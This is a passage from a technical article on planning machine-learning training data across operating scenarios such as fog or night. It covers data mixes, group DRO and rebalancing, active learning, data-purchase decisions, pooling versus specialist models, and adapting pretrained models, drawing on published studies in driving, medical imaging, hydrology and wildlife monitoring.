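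The gain is usually smaller in practice than in the example, because real errors usually fall more slowly than $1/n$. When Rolf and colleagues fitted their model to five data sets, the exponent for a group's own examples was about 0.5 for a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and 0.21 or less for the other four. With $p$ at 0.5, the best split in the fog example is about 81 to 19. That split lowers the average error by only 3% compared with copying the profile, although the error in fog falls by 27%.

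Their experiments, which varied the shares of two groups in a training set of fixed size, showed the same flatness. The average error hardly changed through the middle of the range, although each group's error could change considerably. The average rose sharply only near the extremes, for example when patients aged 55 or over supplied less than 20% of a set of skin photographs. A team can therefore give its weak scenarios a larger share of the data without raising the average error much, as long as no common scenario becomes scarce.

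The formula depends on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that $p$ is the same in every scenario. In the real fits, $p$ often differed between groups. When it does, the best mix changes with the size of the training set, so a ratio that suits 10,000 images may not suit a million.

The other is that extra data never hurt, but Rolf and colleagues found a counterexample in skin photographs pooled from several medical studies. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed harmless marks. When they left that study out, the model got better at ranking malignant marks above harmless ones in the remaining studies. Its score for this ranking (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

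### Which scenarios need their own data

The difficulty $d_i$ can also be close to zero, and then buying images of that scenario wastes money. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, measured how much a model improves on a group when it trains on examples of that group. They took a model already trained on a random sample of the data and trained it further on 11 sets of equal size, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100% across the sets.

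The results varied widely. A model for detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether all or none of the further training images showed older patients. A model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its further training had included no images from that source.

The usual rules of thumb did not predict which groups would gain from more examples of their own. Some groups that were scarce in the original data or had poor accuracy at the start improved little or not at all. The distance between groups in the model's internal representation was a better predictor. If old and young patients' X-rays produce similar internal lists of numbers, what the model learns from one group carries over to the other, but if the lists fall in separate regions, the model needs examples from both.

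A team can check this before buying anything by running its existing images through its current model, though it needs some images of every scenario to make the comparison. The X-ray model's first round of training probably also included older patients, so the result does not show that a scenario can be left out of training altogether.

### Training for the worst scenario

Setting a minimum accuracy for each scenario can require a very different data mix from minimizing the average error. In the invented case where fog is four times as difficult, the 60 to 40 split gives an average error of 2.5% but an error of 10% in fog. Minimizing the worst error takes 2,000 clear images and 8,000 fog images, which gives an error of 5% in both conditions and so doubles the average to 5%.

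Engineers can also change the training procedure and leave the data alone. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the examples, so a scenario with 1% of the examples has about 1% of the influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_g$ for its average penalty on examples from group $g$. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of the groups with the most error. Engineers must label every training example with its group, but the finished model does not need those labels.

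Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on three data sets, each with a misleading shortcut. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

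| Accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, average | 97.3% | 94.8% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary training, worst group | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, worst group | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Group DRO stopped early, worst group | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| Group DRO stopped early, average | 93.2% | 91.8% | 81.4% |

Group DRO alone made almost no difference on two of the three sets. The networks were large enough to memorise nearly every training example, including the rare ones, so every group had little training error left to reduce. Stopping training early prevented this. Accuracy on the worst group was then 12 to 47 points higher than with ordinary training, while average accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower. Early stopping did not help ordinary training, which reached only 6.7% accuracy on the worst group of birds.

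#### Rebalancing

Simpler methods can achieve much of this gain. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with two ways of balancing the groups. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. Reweighting keeps every example but samples the rare groups more often during training. Across the same three data sets and a fourth data set of toxic online comments, mean worst-group accuracy was 73.5% with ordinary training, 78.4% with reweighting, 78.8% with subsampling and 80.5% with group DRO.

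Group DRO's lead came entirely from the sentence pairs, where it scored 78.0% against 68.9% for subsampling. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Subsampling was also about seven times faster. On Waterbirds, subsampling used 224 images, 56 from each of four groups, and scored 89.1%, the highest of any method.

That result probably overstates how well subsampling would work for weather. The rare birds are hard because a shortcut fails on them, and discarding most of the other pictures removes the shortcut. Fog is hard at least partly because the camera receives less information, and discarding clear-weather images doesn't change that. Discarding examples helped little with the sentence pairs, where the shortcut helps with only a small part of the data.

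Ordinary training scored 85.5% on the worst group of birds in this study, against 60.0% in the work of Sagawa and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from how Idrissi and colleagues chose the training settings and the stopping point. They picked whatever gave the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a set of examples kept aside for such choices. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A team that can label only some of its data by scenario should therefore label the validation set first.

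#### What later work has found

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that balancing the classes by repeating rare examples or giving them heavier weights made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training on the celebrity and comment data. This probably happened because the network memorised the few examples it kept seeing. Discarding data to balance the classes caused a different problem on Waterbirds, where it also removed some of the rare birds. Balancing by scenario is safer than balancing by answer. Idrissi and colleagues found that discarding examples to equalise the answers alone left mean worst-group accuracy at 69.6%, lower than with ordinary training.

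A compromise is to correct the proportions only partly, so that a few examples don't dominate training. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) tested this on records used to predict reoffending, where one group made up 10% of the training data and 50% of the test data. Partial correction raised accuracy from 65.2% to 66.8%. On income data, the gain was only 0.3 points. The gains can be much larger when the mismatch reduces accuracy more. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on shifted income data from 8% to 56%.

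Progress seems to have stalled on the standard version of the problem, in which only the groups' proportions change. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) leaves out tests of this kind, on the grounds that existing methods now perform alike on them and further tuning brings no improvement. Changes within a group are harder to handle. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group of birds. Most methods lost accuracy on their worst group, and one lost about 35%. A team could see a similar loss if it treats fog as a single band and has only haze in its data for that band.

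Without scenario labels, the gains from robust methods are small and uncertain. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods on five tabular datasets. An ordinary network had a mean worst-group score of 44.7. Three robust methods that do not use group labels scored 43.2, 45.6 and 47.8, and XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, scored 46.0 with no special treatment of groups.

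All these procedures work with the data the team already has. Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting and group DRO helped most when one group was very scarce, but even then helped less than a well-chosen mix would have. If the team can still collect data, it should correct the mix first.

### Learning the mix from data

A team rarely knows the difficulties and exponents in advance, but it can estimate them from a small trial. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with a model that predicts readers' ratings from their book reviews. They drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy, fitted the curves, and calculated the mix that should minimize the error in whichever genre had the higher error. They then drew a new training set with that mix. On average, it gave a lower error in the worse genre than an equal split or the real proportions did, without raising the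 overall error.

The recommendation was very unstable across repeated trials with ten different pilot samples. The recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from almost nothing to 82% for 40,000 reviews. A pilot can guide the next purchase of about the same size, but it is a poor basis for planning one eight times as large.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculate how the next purchase of data should change the mix, instead of calculating a final mix. They treat a network's features as bell-shaped clusters, one for each group. They then work out how accurate the best simple classifier would be, given each group's share of the data and the separation between clusters. The derivative of that accuracy with respect to the shares shows which groups to add to and which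 to cut. The method needs only an estimate of the separation, which a team can get from a model it has already trained, so it doesn't have to train dozens of models on different mixes.

Their calculation also shows that an exact balance matters little. They predicted accuracy, averaged equally over four groups, for 117,649 possible mixes of those groups. The balanced mix had a predicted accuracy of 0.921, and a tenth of all the mixes reached at least about 0.918. They then trained real networks on 343 mixes for each of four data sets of images and text. Many unbalanced mixes matched the balanced one, and some beat it.

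Pan and colleagues found that following the calculated direction improved accuracy faster than moving straight towards balance, but they tested this from three starting mixes chosen because the theory predicted a large difference. From one of these mixes, repeating rare examples to reach the calculated mix gave a worst-group accuracy of 0.541, compared with 0.366 for repeating them until the groups were equal. The reported gain for discarding examples is harder to trust, because the table lists the balanced version's average over groups as 0.777, below its worst-group accuracy of 0.837, which is impossible.

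The average in this work gives every group equal weight. A team with an operational profile would have to use its own weights instead, which is mathematically possible, but the experiments did not include it.

The same choice arises outside image recognition. Developers of language models have to divide their training text between web pages, books and computer code, and robotics teams combine recordings from different machines and tasks. Both can try many mixes on a small model before they train a large one, but if the exponents differ between sources, the best mix for the small model may not be the best for the large one.

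### Choosing individual examples

After setting a quota of 2,500 fog images, engineers still have to choose which ones to include. A fleet of cars may record millions of images, and the main cost is paying people to label them. In active learning, engineers use the current model to help choose which images to label. They train it on the images labelled so far, use it to score the unlabelled ones, send a batch of the most useful to the labellers, and train it again.

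The most common score is the model's uncertainty, such as how close its top two answers are. *SIMILAR* (Kothawade, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2021) points out that a batch chosen this way can consist of near-copies. If one frame of a foggy junction confuses the model, the next fifty frames of the same video will too, and labelling all of them teaches it little more than labelling one.

Selecting images for diversity avoids the copies. One method repeatedly picks the image furthest from those already chosen, as measured in the model's internal representation. Another narrows the pool to images the model is uncertain about, then picks a varied subset. Many of these methods compare images only within the current batch, so they can pick images of the same junction again in the next round.

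Uncertainty is also a poor guide when the model is confident in unfamiliar conditions. If a team had chosen images to label by how uncertain the overconfident Air Force program was about them, it might never have labelled the ones the program was getting wrong.

Standard methods may also select few examples of a rare class, simply because the pool contains few. The remedy that Kothawade and colleagues propose is to start from a small set of known examples, such as a few photographs of cyclists at night. The program then looks for unlabelled images that resemble them and differ from one another. Write $f(A)$ for a score that grows with the variety in a batch $A$, and $R$ for the known examples. The program chooses the batch with the highest value of

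$$I(A;R) = f(A) + f(R) - f(A \cup R).$$

This value is high when the batch and the known examples are similar, because combining them adds little variety. On standard image collections with rare classes, the method beat earlier ones by about 5 to 18%. The method needs some examples to start from, so it cannot help with a scenario that nobody has recorded.

Deliberate selection distorts the proportions of the data. This is harmless in a training set because the best mix differs from the profile anyway, but the team should not choose its test images the same way.

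### How much more to buy

A team whose model is not yet accurate enough has to decide how many more examples to collect. If it collects too few, it has to send drivers out again to record more, but collecting too many is expensive. Outlining the cars in 100,000 street images takes between 170 and 460 days of continuous work, assuming ten cars per image and 15 to 40 seconds per car.

Extending the learning curve to the target accuracy is the obvious way to estimate how much data is needed, but it is less reliable than it looks. Mahmood and colleagues fitted four types of curve to results from up to 600,000 ImageNet photographs and used them to predict how many photographs the network would need to reach 67% accuracy. The curves' accuracy predictions were off by only 1 to 6 points, but their estimates of the number of photographs were off by 120,000 to 310,000. A learning curve is nearly flat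 by that stage, so a small error in predicted accuracy causes a large error in the estimated amount of data.

Most of the curves underestimated how much data was needed. The researchers recommend aiming somewhat above the real target, by a margin learned from an earlier project, and planning for up to five rounds of collection, refitting the curve after each. In simulations of this approach on several image tasks, three of the four curve types led to collecting between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum amount of data. With a single round, the same margin could lead to collecting far too much. On one driving task, a single round based on a power-law curve gave 58% of the necessary data without the margin and more than 20 times the necessary amount with it.

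These orders take no account of what failure would cost. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, add a price $k$ for each example and a penalty $P$ for missing the target. If the team has $q_0$ examples and can place one order, it should choose the total $q$ that minimises

$$k\,(q - q_0) + P \times \Pr(D > q),$$

where $D$ is the unknown number of examples that the target really requires. The team should keep buying as long as the next example lowers the expected penalty by more than its price.

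They give the example of a start-up that pays $1 per image and loses $1,000,000 if its detector isn't accurate enough. The probabilities below are invented.

| Images bought | Chance that they are enough | Cost of images | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| 150,000 | 80% | $150,000 | $200,000 | $350,000 |
| 200,000 | 95% | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
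| 300,000 | 99% | $300,000 | $10,000 | $310,000 |

The start-up should buy 200,000 images, twice its middle estimate, because running short would cost far more than having some left over. If failure cost only $100,000, the project would not be worth buying data for, because buying none would cost less than any option in the table.

To get the probabilities, the researchers fitted the learning curve many times to random resamples of the early results and looked at how much the estimates varied. They compared this method with extending a single curve, again in simulation and with up to five rounds. The share of targets missed fell from 56% to 2% on ImageNet, and from 23% to 0% and 62% to 0% on the driving datasets BDD100K and nuScenes. When the method met the target, it spent on average 10%, 35% and 4% more than the minimum on the three datasets, respectively. With only one round, it missed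 37% of the ImageNet targets and 52% of the nuScenes targets.

The method also allows for different kinds of data having different prices, as they usually do when a team needs both clear weather and fog. The researchers tested it with two kinds of data, such as labelled and unlabelled driving images. Failures generally fell again, but the calculation was less stable, and its recommended amounts were sometimes far too large. In one single-round test, the average overspend was more than 40 times the minimum cost, even after the researchers removed the most extreme cases. They suggest ignoring any recommendation that the team plainly could not afford.

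The full data set could reach every target in these simulations. A real team has no such guarantee, as the very oblique views of Atlanta showed. The team can set a minimum accuracy for fog instead of a target for average accuracy, and plot the curve for fog alone. If the curve levels off below that minimum after two or three rounds, more images of the same kind will not meet the requirement, and the team should stop buying them.

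## Should one model be trained on everything, or several on separate data sets?

When more images of fog no longer help, a team can train a separate model on only the fog images it already has and use that model when fog appears. Teams can choose between one training set and several whenever their data covers more than one scenario.

### Testing every model in every scenario

Engineers first list candidate training sets, such as summer data, winter data and a mixture. They train one model on each set and test every model in every scenario, using the same test images for all models. Then they look for a single model that meets the requirement. If none does, they look for the smallest group of models that together meet it.

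In an invented case, four scenarios are equally common, and the requirement is an average accuracy of 85% with a floor of 80%.

| Trained on | Summer day | Summer night | Winter day | Winter night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer data | 96% | 94% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Winter data | 72% | 70% | 95% | 90% | 81.75% |
| Mixed data | 90% | 88% | 87% | 82% | 86.75% |
| Summer and winter models with a perfect switch | 96% | 94% | 95% | 90% | 93.75% |

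Only the mixed model passes alone. The last row adds a switch, a rule or program that decides which model handles each input. If the switch never errs, the accuracy of a group of models $G$ in scenario $i$ is that of its best member:

$$a_{G,i} = \max_{j \in G} a_{j,i}$$

Engineers can calculate this for any group of data sets from the table without training another model. Ten candidate sets give 45 pairs, which a spreadsheet can check at once.

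The mixed model meets the accuracy requirement, so the team doesn't need the pair. If the required average were 90%, only the pair would meet it. The pair takes more work to run, because the team has to test and update two models and a switch that can fail.

When the switch picks the wrong model, accuracy in the four scenarios falls to 72%, 70%, 70% and 60%, an average of 68%. If it errs in a share $s$ of cases, equally often in every scenario, the pair's average accuracy in per cent is

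$$A(s) = 93.75\,(1-s) + 68\,s = 93.75 - 25.75\,s.$$

This stays above the mixed model's 86.75% unless the switch is wrong more than about 27% of the time, so even a mediocre switch would be good enough.

The switch's errors do more harm if they cluster. Suppose the switch errs only on winter nights, when it sends 40% of the images to the summer model. Its overall error rate is 10%, and the pair's average accuracy is still 90.75%, but accuracy on winter nights drops to 78%, below the floor. Clustering is likely because dark, snowy images are hard for the switch for the same reasons they are hard for the models.

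The switch here could be a calendar, although it would fail when snow fell in May. Fog doesn't come on predictable dates, so a switch for fog has to be a model too. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Foggy Scene* (2019) describes a system with one specialist for clear weather and one for fog. Its switch is a classifier trained on clear street photographs and on versions of them with three densities of artificial fog. The training set has no rain, so the classifier must still label a rainy street "clear" or "fog", unless the team adds rain as another class.

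### When pooling beats splitting

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a team has $n$ examples spread evenly over $k$ scenarios. Estimation error, which comes from having too few examples, is $c/n$ for a model trained on all of them. This pooled model also has to compromise between the scenarios, which adds a mismatch error $M$. Separate models avoid the compromise, but each learns from only $n/k$ examples:

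$$E_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{c}{n} + M, \qquad E_{\text{separate}} = \frac{c}{n/k} = \frac{kc}{n}$$

Pooling wins when $M < (k-1)\,c/n$. With four scenarios, a mismatch error of 3% and $c = 100$, the errors are as follows.

| Total examples | One pooled model | Four separate models |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 5.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 4% |
| 40,000 | 3.25% | 1% |

It is better to train one model on all the data when there is little of it, but a large data set may be worth splitting among several models. Spreading the same amount of data across more scenarios also favours a single model. RAND, a research organisation, similarly warns that splitting maintenance data by base leaves too little to learn from.

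*A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for federated learning, in which phones or hospitals train models together without sharing their data. Its mismatch term is $R^2$, the average squared distance between each participant's ideal parameters and the mean of them all. The pooled error is of order $1/n + R^2$, and the separate error is of order $k/n$. When $R^2$ is below about $k/n$, no method can guarantee a much lower error than pooling, and when $R^2$ is above that, no method can guarantee a much lower error than separate training.

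"Much lower" allows for a constant factor, so a method between the two may still be useful. The proof also assumes that the training penalty has a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks in general. Chen and colleagues suggest training both ways and using whichever approach gives the lower test error, which is easier to apply because it doesn't require knowing $R^2$.

Real data can depart from this simple model in ways that favor either choice. Estimation error usually falls more slowly than $1/n$, so splitting the data raises it less. If it falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, for example, splitting the data four ways only doubles it. But the mismatch error of a single model may be close to zero, because the scenario is often visible in the input. A large network can learn to process dark images differently from bright ones, and so do the work of several specialized models. More mismatch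 remains when similar inputs need different answers, as when patients with similar records have different risks at two hospitals.

### Comparisons under changing weather

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) includes a real table of this kind, based on 4,006 photographs of Swiss roads. The task was to assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or person. The score for each class is the number of pixels that both the network and the correct labels assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. These scores are averaged over the classes and given as a percentage, so a perfect network scores 100. Each specialist was trained on 400 images of one condition, and the pooled network on all 1,600. DeepLabv3+, one of the four network designs, scored as follows.

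| Tested in | Trained on normal conditions | Trained on fog | Trained on night | Trained on rain | Trained on snow | Trained on all four adverse conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 59.2 | 69.1 |
| Night | 25.0 | 40.7 | 59.2 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 60.9 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 63.5 | 55.6 | 73.5 | 69.3 | 74.1 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 63.5 | 70.5 | 69.6 |

The pooled network beat the specialists in every condition except snow. Over the whole test set it scored 70.0, against 69.6 for the four specialists with a perfect switch, and a real switch could only have done worse. Pooling also led with the other three designs, by 0.4, 2.5 and 4.1 points. Adding clear-weather photographs from another data set barely lowered the strongest design's score in adverse conditions, from 75.0 to 74.8, and raised its score in clear weather from 80.4 to 81.2.

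The pooled networks were trained on four times as many images as each specialist, so the comparison doesn't show that variety itself helped. It does match the choice a team faces with a fixed collection of images. Specialists might match the pooled networks if they had far more data, as the simple model suggests, but these images took an average of 3.3 hours each to label.

*LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same photographs with newer, small networks designed to run in real time, all first trained on artificial fog. Pooling the data again gave higher scores, by up to 12 points at night, although these scores come from only about 100 validation images per condition. With two transformer networks, a more recent design, the average lead was just under two points.

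One pattern from the earlier study held up less well. There, the night specialist scored 55.6 in rain but the rain specialist scored only 46.0 at night, which suggested that a network learns more from night images that it can use in other conditions. With one of the networks that Leta and colleagues tested, the two scores were nearly equal, at 43.4 and 42.8.

Specialised networks sometimes do better than one trained on mixed data. In *survAIval* (2023), networks adapted to rain and to night recognised people better in those conditions than a network trained on a mixture, though the network adapted to fog did worse than the one trained on the mixture. A score averaged over 19 classes could easily miss this, and people are the class a driver most needs to see.

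How much training on one condition helps in another can also differ between data sets. On the Swiss roads, training on rain gave a much higher score in snow than training on normal conditions did. *IDD-AW* (2023), which covers unstructured traffic in bad weather, reports that only training on snow brought a significant gain in snow. A team therefore needs its own table of these scores, and the Swiss result alone is not a reason to drop snow from a pooled set.

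### Comparisons across places and sensors

Pooling also improved average accuracy in a study of 531 US river basins. In *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) compared networks trained to predict river flow on one basin each with networks trained on all the basins together. Traditional hydrological models, by contrast, do better when experts fit them to a single basin, probably because they have too few parameters to represent many different rivers.

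Part of the explanation is that a network can't predict a flow above a ceiling set by its weights, because its output is a weighted sum of internal values between −1 and 1. Each network trained on one basin learned its ceiling from the floods in that basin's records. In the test years, more than 6,000 measured flows were above these networks' ceilings, while only 10 were above the pooled network's.

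Kratzert and colleagues also tried a compromise, training separate networks on groups of similar basins. These networks did better than those trained on random groups of the same size, but worse on average than the network trained on all the basins. It is an open question whether the single network would still do better with many more basins, and the simple model gives some reason to doubt it.

The pooled network was still not the best model in some basins, and the researchers could not reliably predict which ones, even from scores in the validation years. A specialist's small lead in a train-and-test table may therefore vanish in the next season. A large lead, such as the winter model's 30 points on winter nights in the invented table, is safer to act on.

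A model trained on pooled data from several hospitals can do well at those hospitals and poorly at others. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) studied 44,837 patients leaving intensive care at three Dutch hospitals. The models predicted who would die or return to intensive care within seven days. The scores measure how well each model ranks patients by risk (50 is chance).

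| Tested at | Trained at Maasstad | Trained at OLVG | Trained at Amsterdam UMC | Trained at Maasstad and OLVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 70.9 | 70.5 | 69.2 | 70.9 |
| OLVG | 68.9 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 69.7 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 71.1 |

Pooling data from two hospitals neither helped nor hurt the model's performance at either one. Each hospital already had more patients than the 7,300 to 8,800 the researchers had calculated they needed, which may be why the extra data made so little difference. At the third hospital, the pooled model scored 5.4 points lower than the local one.

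Most of that gap seems to come from the pooled model overestimating risk for heart-surgery patients relative to the rest. It gave them an average risk of 6.8%, when the true figure at Amsterdam was 2.2%. Within each group, the pooled model trailed by only 1.4 points for heart-surgery patients and 1.6 for the rest. Correcting the predicted risk for heart-surgery patients might close much of the gap without a separate model.

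With sensors, the quality of the data can matter more than an exact match to the conditions of use. *FEEL* (2026) compares models that recognise emotions from body signals such as the pulse. Models trained on recordings from high-quality laboratory devices transferred well to other wearables, but those trained on data from custom-built wearables transferred poorly because of noise and variation between sensors. Models trained only in laboratory settings also transferred poorly, so the best source may be a good device worn in ordinary life. Pooling does not always improve models trained on sensor data either. *ActiTect*, which uses movement sensors to screen for a sleep disorder, ranked people about as well after its developers pooled data from several centres, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on people with and without the disorder) fell slightly.

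### How pooling can do harm

Rolf and colleagues' model for skin photographs improved when they left out one study's data. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in chest X-rays from four hospital data sets. They trained one model on a single hospital's data and another on that data plus a second hospital's, then tested both on patients from both hospitals. They grouped the patients by hospital and by whether they were sick or healthy. In 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diagnoses, adding the second hospital's data lowered accuracy on whichever group the model classified least accurately.

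The likely cause is a shortcut that exists only in the pooled data. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the X-rays in one hospital's data set and 1.3% in another's. X-rays also carry traces of each hospital's equipment and routines, so a network can recognise the hospital and adjust its guess to match the pneumonia rate there. This makes it more accurate on sick patients at the first hospital and healthy patients at the second, but less accurate on everyone else. Accuracy changed this way in 37 of the 47 cases.

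When the researchers kept the training set the same size, the share of combinations that got worse rose from 43% to 51%. Discarding examples until both hospitals had the same disease rate often helped, but not always. The models were weak, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16% for pneumonia. A different cut-off for calling an X-ray positive might have changed some of the results.

When data sets are pooled, visible differences between them can let a network act as several specialists, but they can also let it guess the answer from the source of an image. If most of the images of broken-down lorries come from the winter collection, for example, the network may learn that snow means a breakdown. Before pooling, a team should check whether the answers occur in different proportions in each source.

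### Mixtures of experts and ensembles

A mixture of experts puts the switch inside the model. It contains several sub-networks, the experts, and a router that gives each one a weight for every input:

$$f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x)\, f_j(x), \qquad \sum_j g_j(x) = 1$$

Here $f_j$ is the output of expert $j$ and $g_j$ is its weight. Engineers train the router and the experts together, usually without labelling the scenarios, so the experts may divide the work in ways unrelated to fog or night. A team therefore can't assume that there is a "fog expert" to test separately. It has to test the whole model in each scenario, as it would any pooled model. This design can save computing power. *Efficient Mixture of Geographical Species for On Device Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) extracts smaller models for particular locations from a general wildlife model, so that they can run on the cameras.

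An ensemble has no switch at all. Every model processes every input, and the system averages their outputs. If $J$ models have errors with the same variance $v$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

$$\rho v + \frac{(1-\rho)\,v}{J}.$$

Averaging ten models reduces the variance by only 9% if the correlation between them is 0.9, but by 63% if it is 0.3. Training the models on different data sets is one way to lower the correlation. The ten networks in each ensemble in the river study differed only in their random starting values, so averaging them reduced the variation caused by those values but did not combine models trained on different data.

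The formula assumes that all the models are about equally good. On winter nights, the summer model is wrong 40% of the time. If it is also overconfident, as the Air Force's target-recognition program was, it can outweigh the winter model when their outputs are averaged. Ensembles therefore suit models that are all adequate in a scenario, while a switch is more suitable when the models have very different strengths.

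### Adapting a large pretrained model to each site

Many teams now start from a pretrained model, which another organisation has already trained on a very large and varied collection, and continue the training on their own examples. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark for mixtures of experts, calls this the "general-then-specialized" pathway. It falls between pooling and splitting. One explicit version, which Chen and colleagues analyse, penalises each local model for moving away from a shared one:

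$$\min_{\theta_i}\; L_i(\theta_i) + \lambda\,\lVert \theta_i - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

Here $L_i$ is the training penalty on site $i$'s data and $\theta_0$ holds the shared parameters. A very large $\lambda$ gives every site the same model, and a $\lambda$ of zero gives fully separate ones.

The largest test of whether a pretrained model is enough by itself used images from 546 fixed wildlife cameras. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran BioCLIP 2, a model that can name more than 800,000 species, on these images and gave it a list of the species expected at each site. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 sites and between 50% and 80% at 162.

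Adapting the model carelessly made it worse. At 20 sites chosen to cover the whole range, the researchers retrained it on all the images collected so far and tested it on the following period. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. Two species typically make up about 71% of a camera's images, so the model learned too much about them and too little about the rest. The animals and the background also changed between periods. Military units that retrain models in the field, as some have proposed, could easily have the same problem with small, unbalanced data sets.

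A better training method, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains only a small set of added ones, with a penalty that corrects for how common each species is, raised the average to 82.2%. Accuracy still fell at five of the 20 sites, including four of the six where the unadapted model had been most accurate. Stopping adaptation too soon also reduced accuracy. At eight sites with long records, a model adapted only on the first quarter of the periods scored 73.1% afterwards, compared with 76.2% for the unadapted model and 84.9% for one adapted on all the available periods.

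The model's confidence gave only a moderate indication of which sites would need adapting, and simple rules for deciding when to update the model did no better than chance. So a team still has to label some local images and test both the original and adapted versions.

Adapting a model may improve its labels more than its ability to recognise animals. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, adapted DeepFaune, a French wildlife model, to 28 British classes. DeepFaune has a single class for squirrels, so it cannot separate the red squirrels that people want to protect from the grey ones they want to control. On about 20,000 images from British volunteers, the adapted model was 88.8% accurate and the latest DeepFaune 56.5%. When Fergus scored both on DeepFaune's broader classes, DeepFaune was 91.4% accurate and the adapted model 88.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant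 after allowing for differences between volunteers.

The latest DeepFaune used a newer pretrained network than the one he had adapted. Repeating the procedure on the newer network cut the gap to 0.8 points with no new data. Training on a tenth of the images, about 150 per class, took about 22 minutes and gave nearly the same accuracy as training on all of them. If local adaptation takes this little time and data, a team can redo it whenever a better general model appears.

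Researchers in a specialised field may also consider building a large pretrained model of their own. In medicine, the results mostly favour adapting a general one. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) finds that medical models often did better on the kinds of image they were built for, but that general models matched or beat them in the vast majority of settings after light adaptation. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) compares models on four retinal imaging tasks. A large model pretrained on retinal images was worth having only for the hardest task, grading diabetic eye disease. On the other three, networks a tenth of its size, pretrained on ordinary photographs, did as well or better.

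General pretraining can help even when the model has learned nothing obviously relevant. *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (2025) tests general models on signals from wearable pulse sensors. Before further training on pulse data, one model's features were no more useful than those of a network with random parameters. Yet early in that training, the model did better on about 12 of 15 tasks than a network trained from scratch. Poor performance before adaptation is therefore not enough reason to reject a general model.

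Whether a general model can replace a specialist depends on more than accuracy. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) distinguishes accuracy, the number of examples a model needs and the computing power it uses, and points out that a general model can match a specialist on one of these but not another. For example, a battery-powered wildlife camera may need a small specialist even if a large general model in a data centre recognises every animal just as well.

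## How can data be obtained for scenarios that rarely happen?

Fergus needed only about 150 images of each class to adapt a wildlife model, but for some scenarios ordinary recording may not supply 150 images in years. If a scenario turns up once in 10,000 records, a team that wants 1,000 examples needs about ten million records. In general, to collect $k$ examples of a scenario that makes up a share $p$ of the records, a team needs about

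$$N = \frac{k}{p}$$

records. This is an average, and luck matters when the numbers are small. A batch of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no example at all.

A combination of conditions can be rare even when each condition is fairly common. Suppose that 2% of driving takes place in snow, 5% passes through roadworks, and one set of roadworks in ten has a worker standing in the lane. If these conditions are independent, all three occur together in one of every 10,000 records. Road crews probably avoid working in snow, so the combination would be even rarer.

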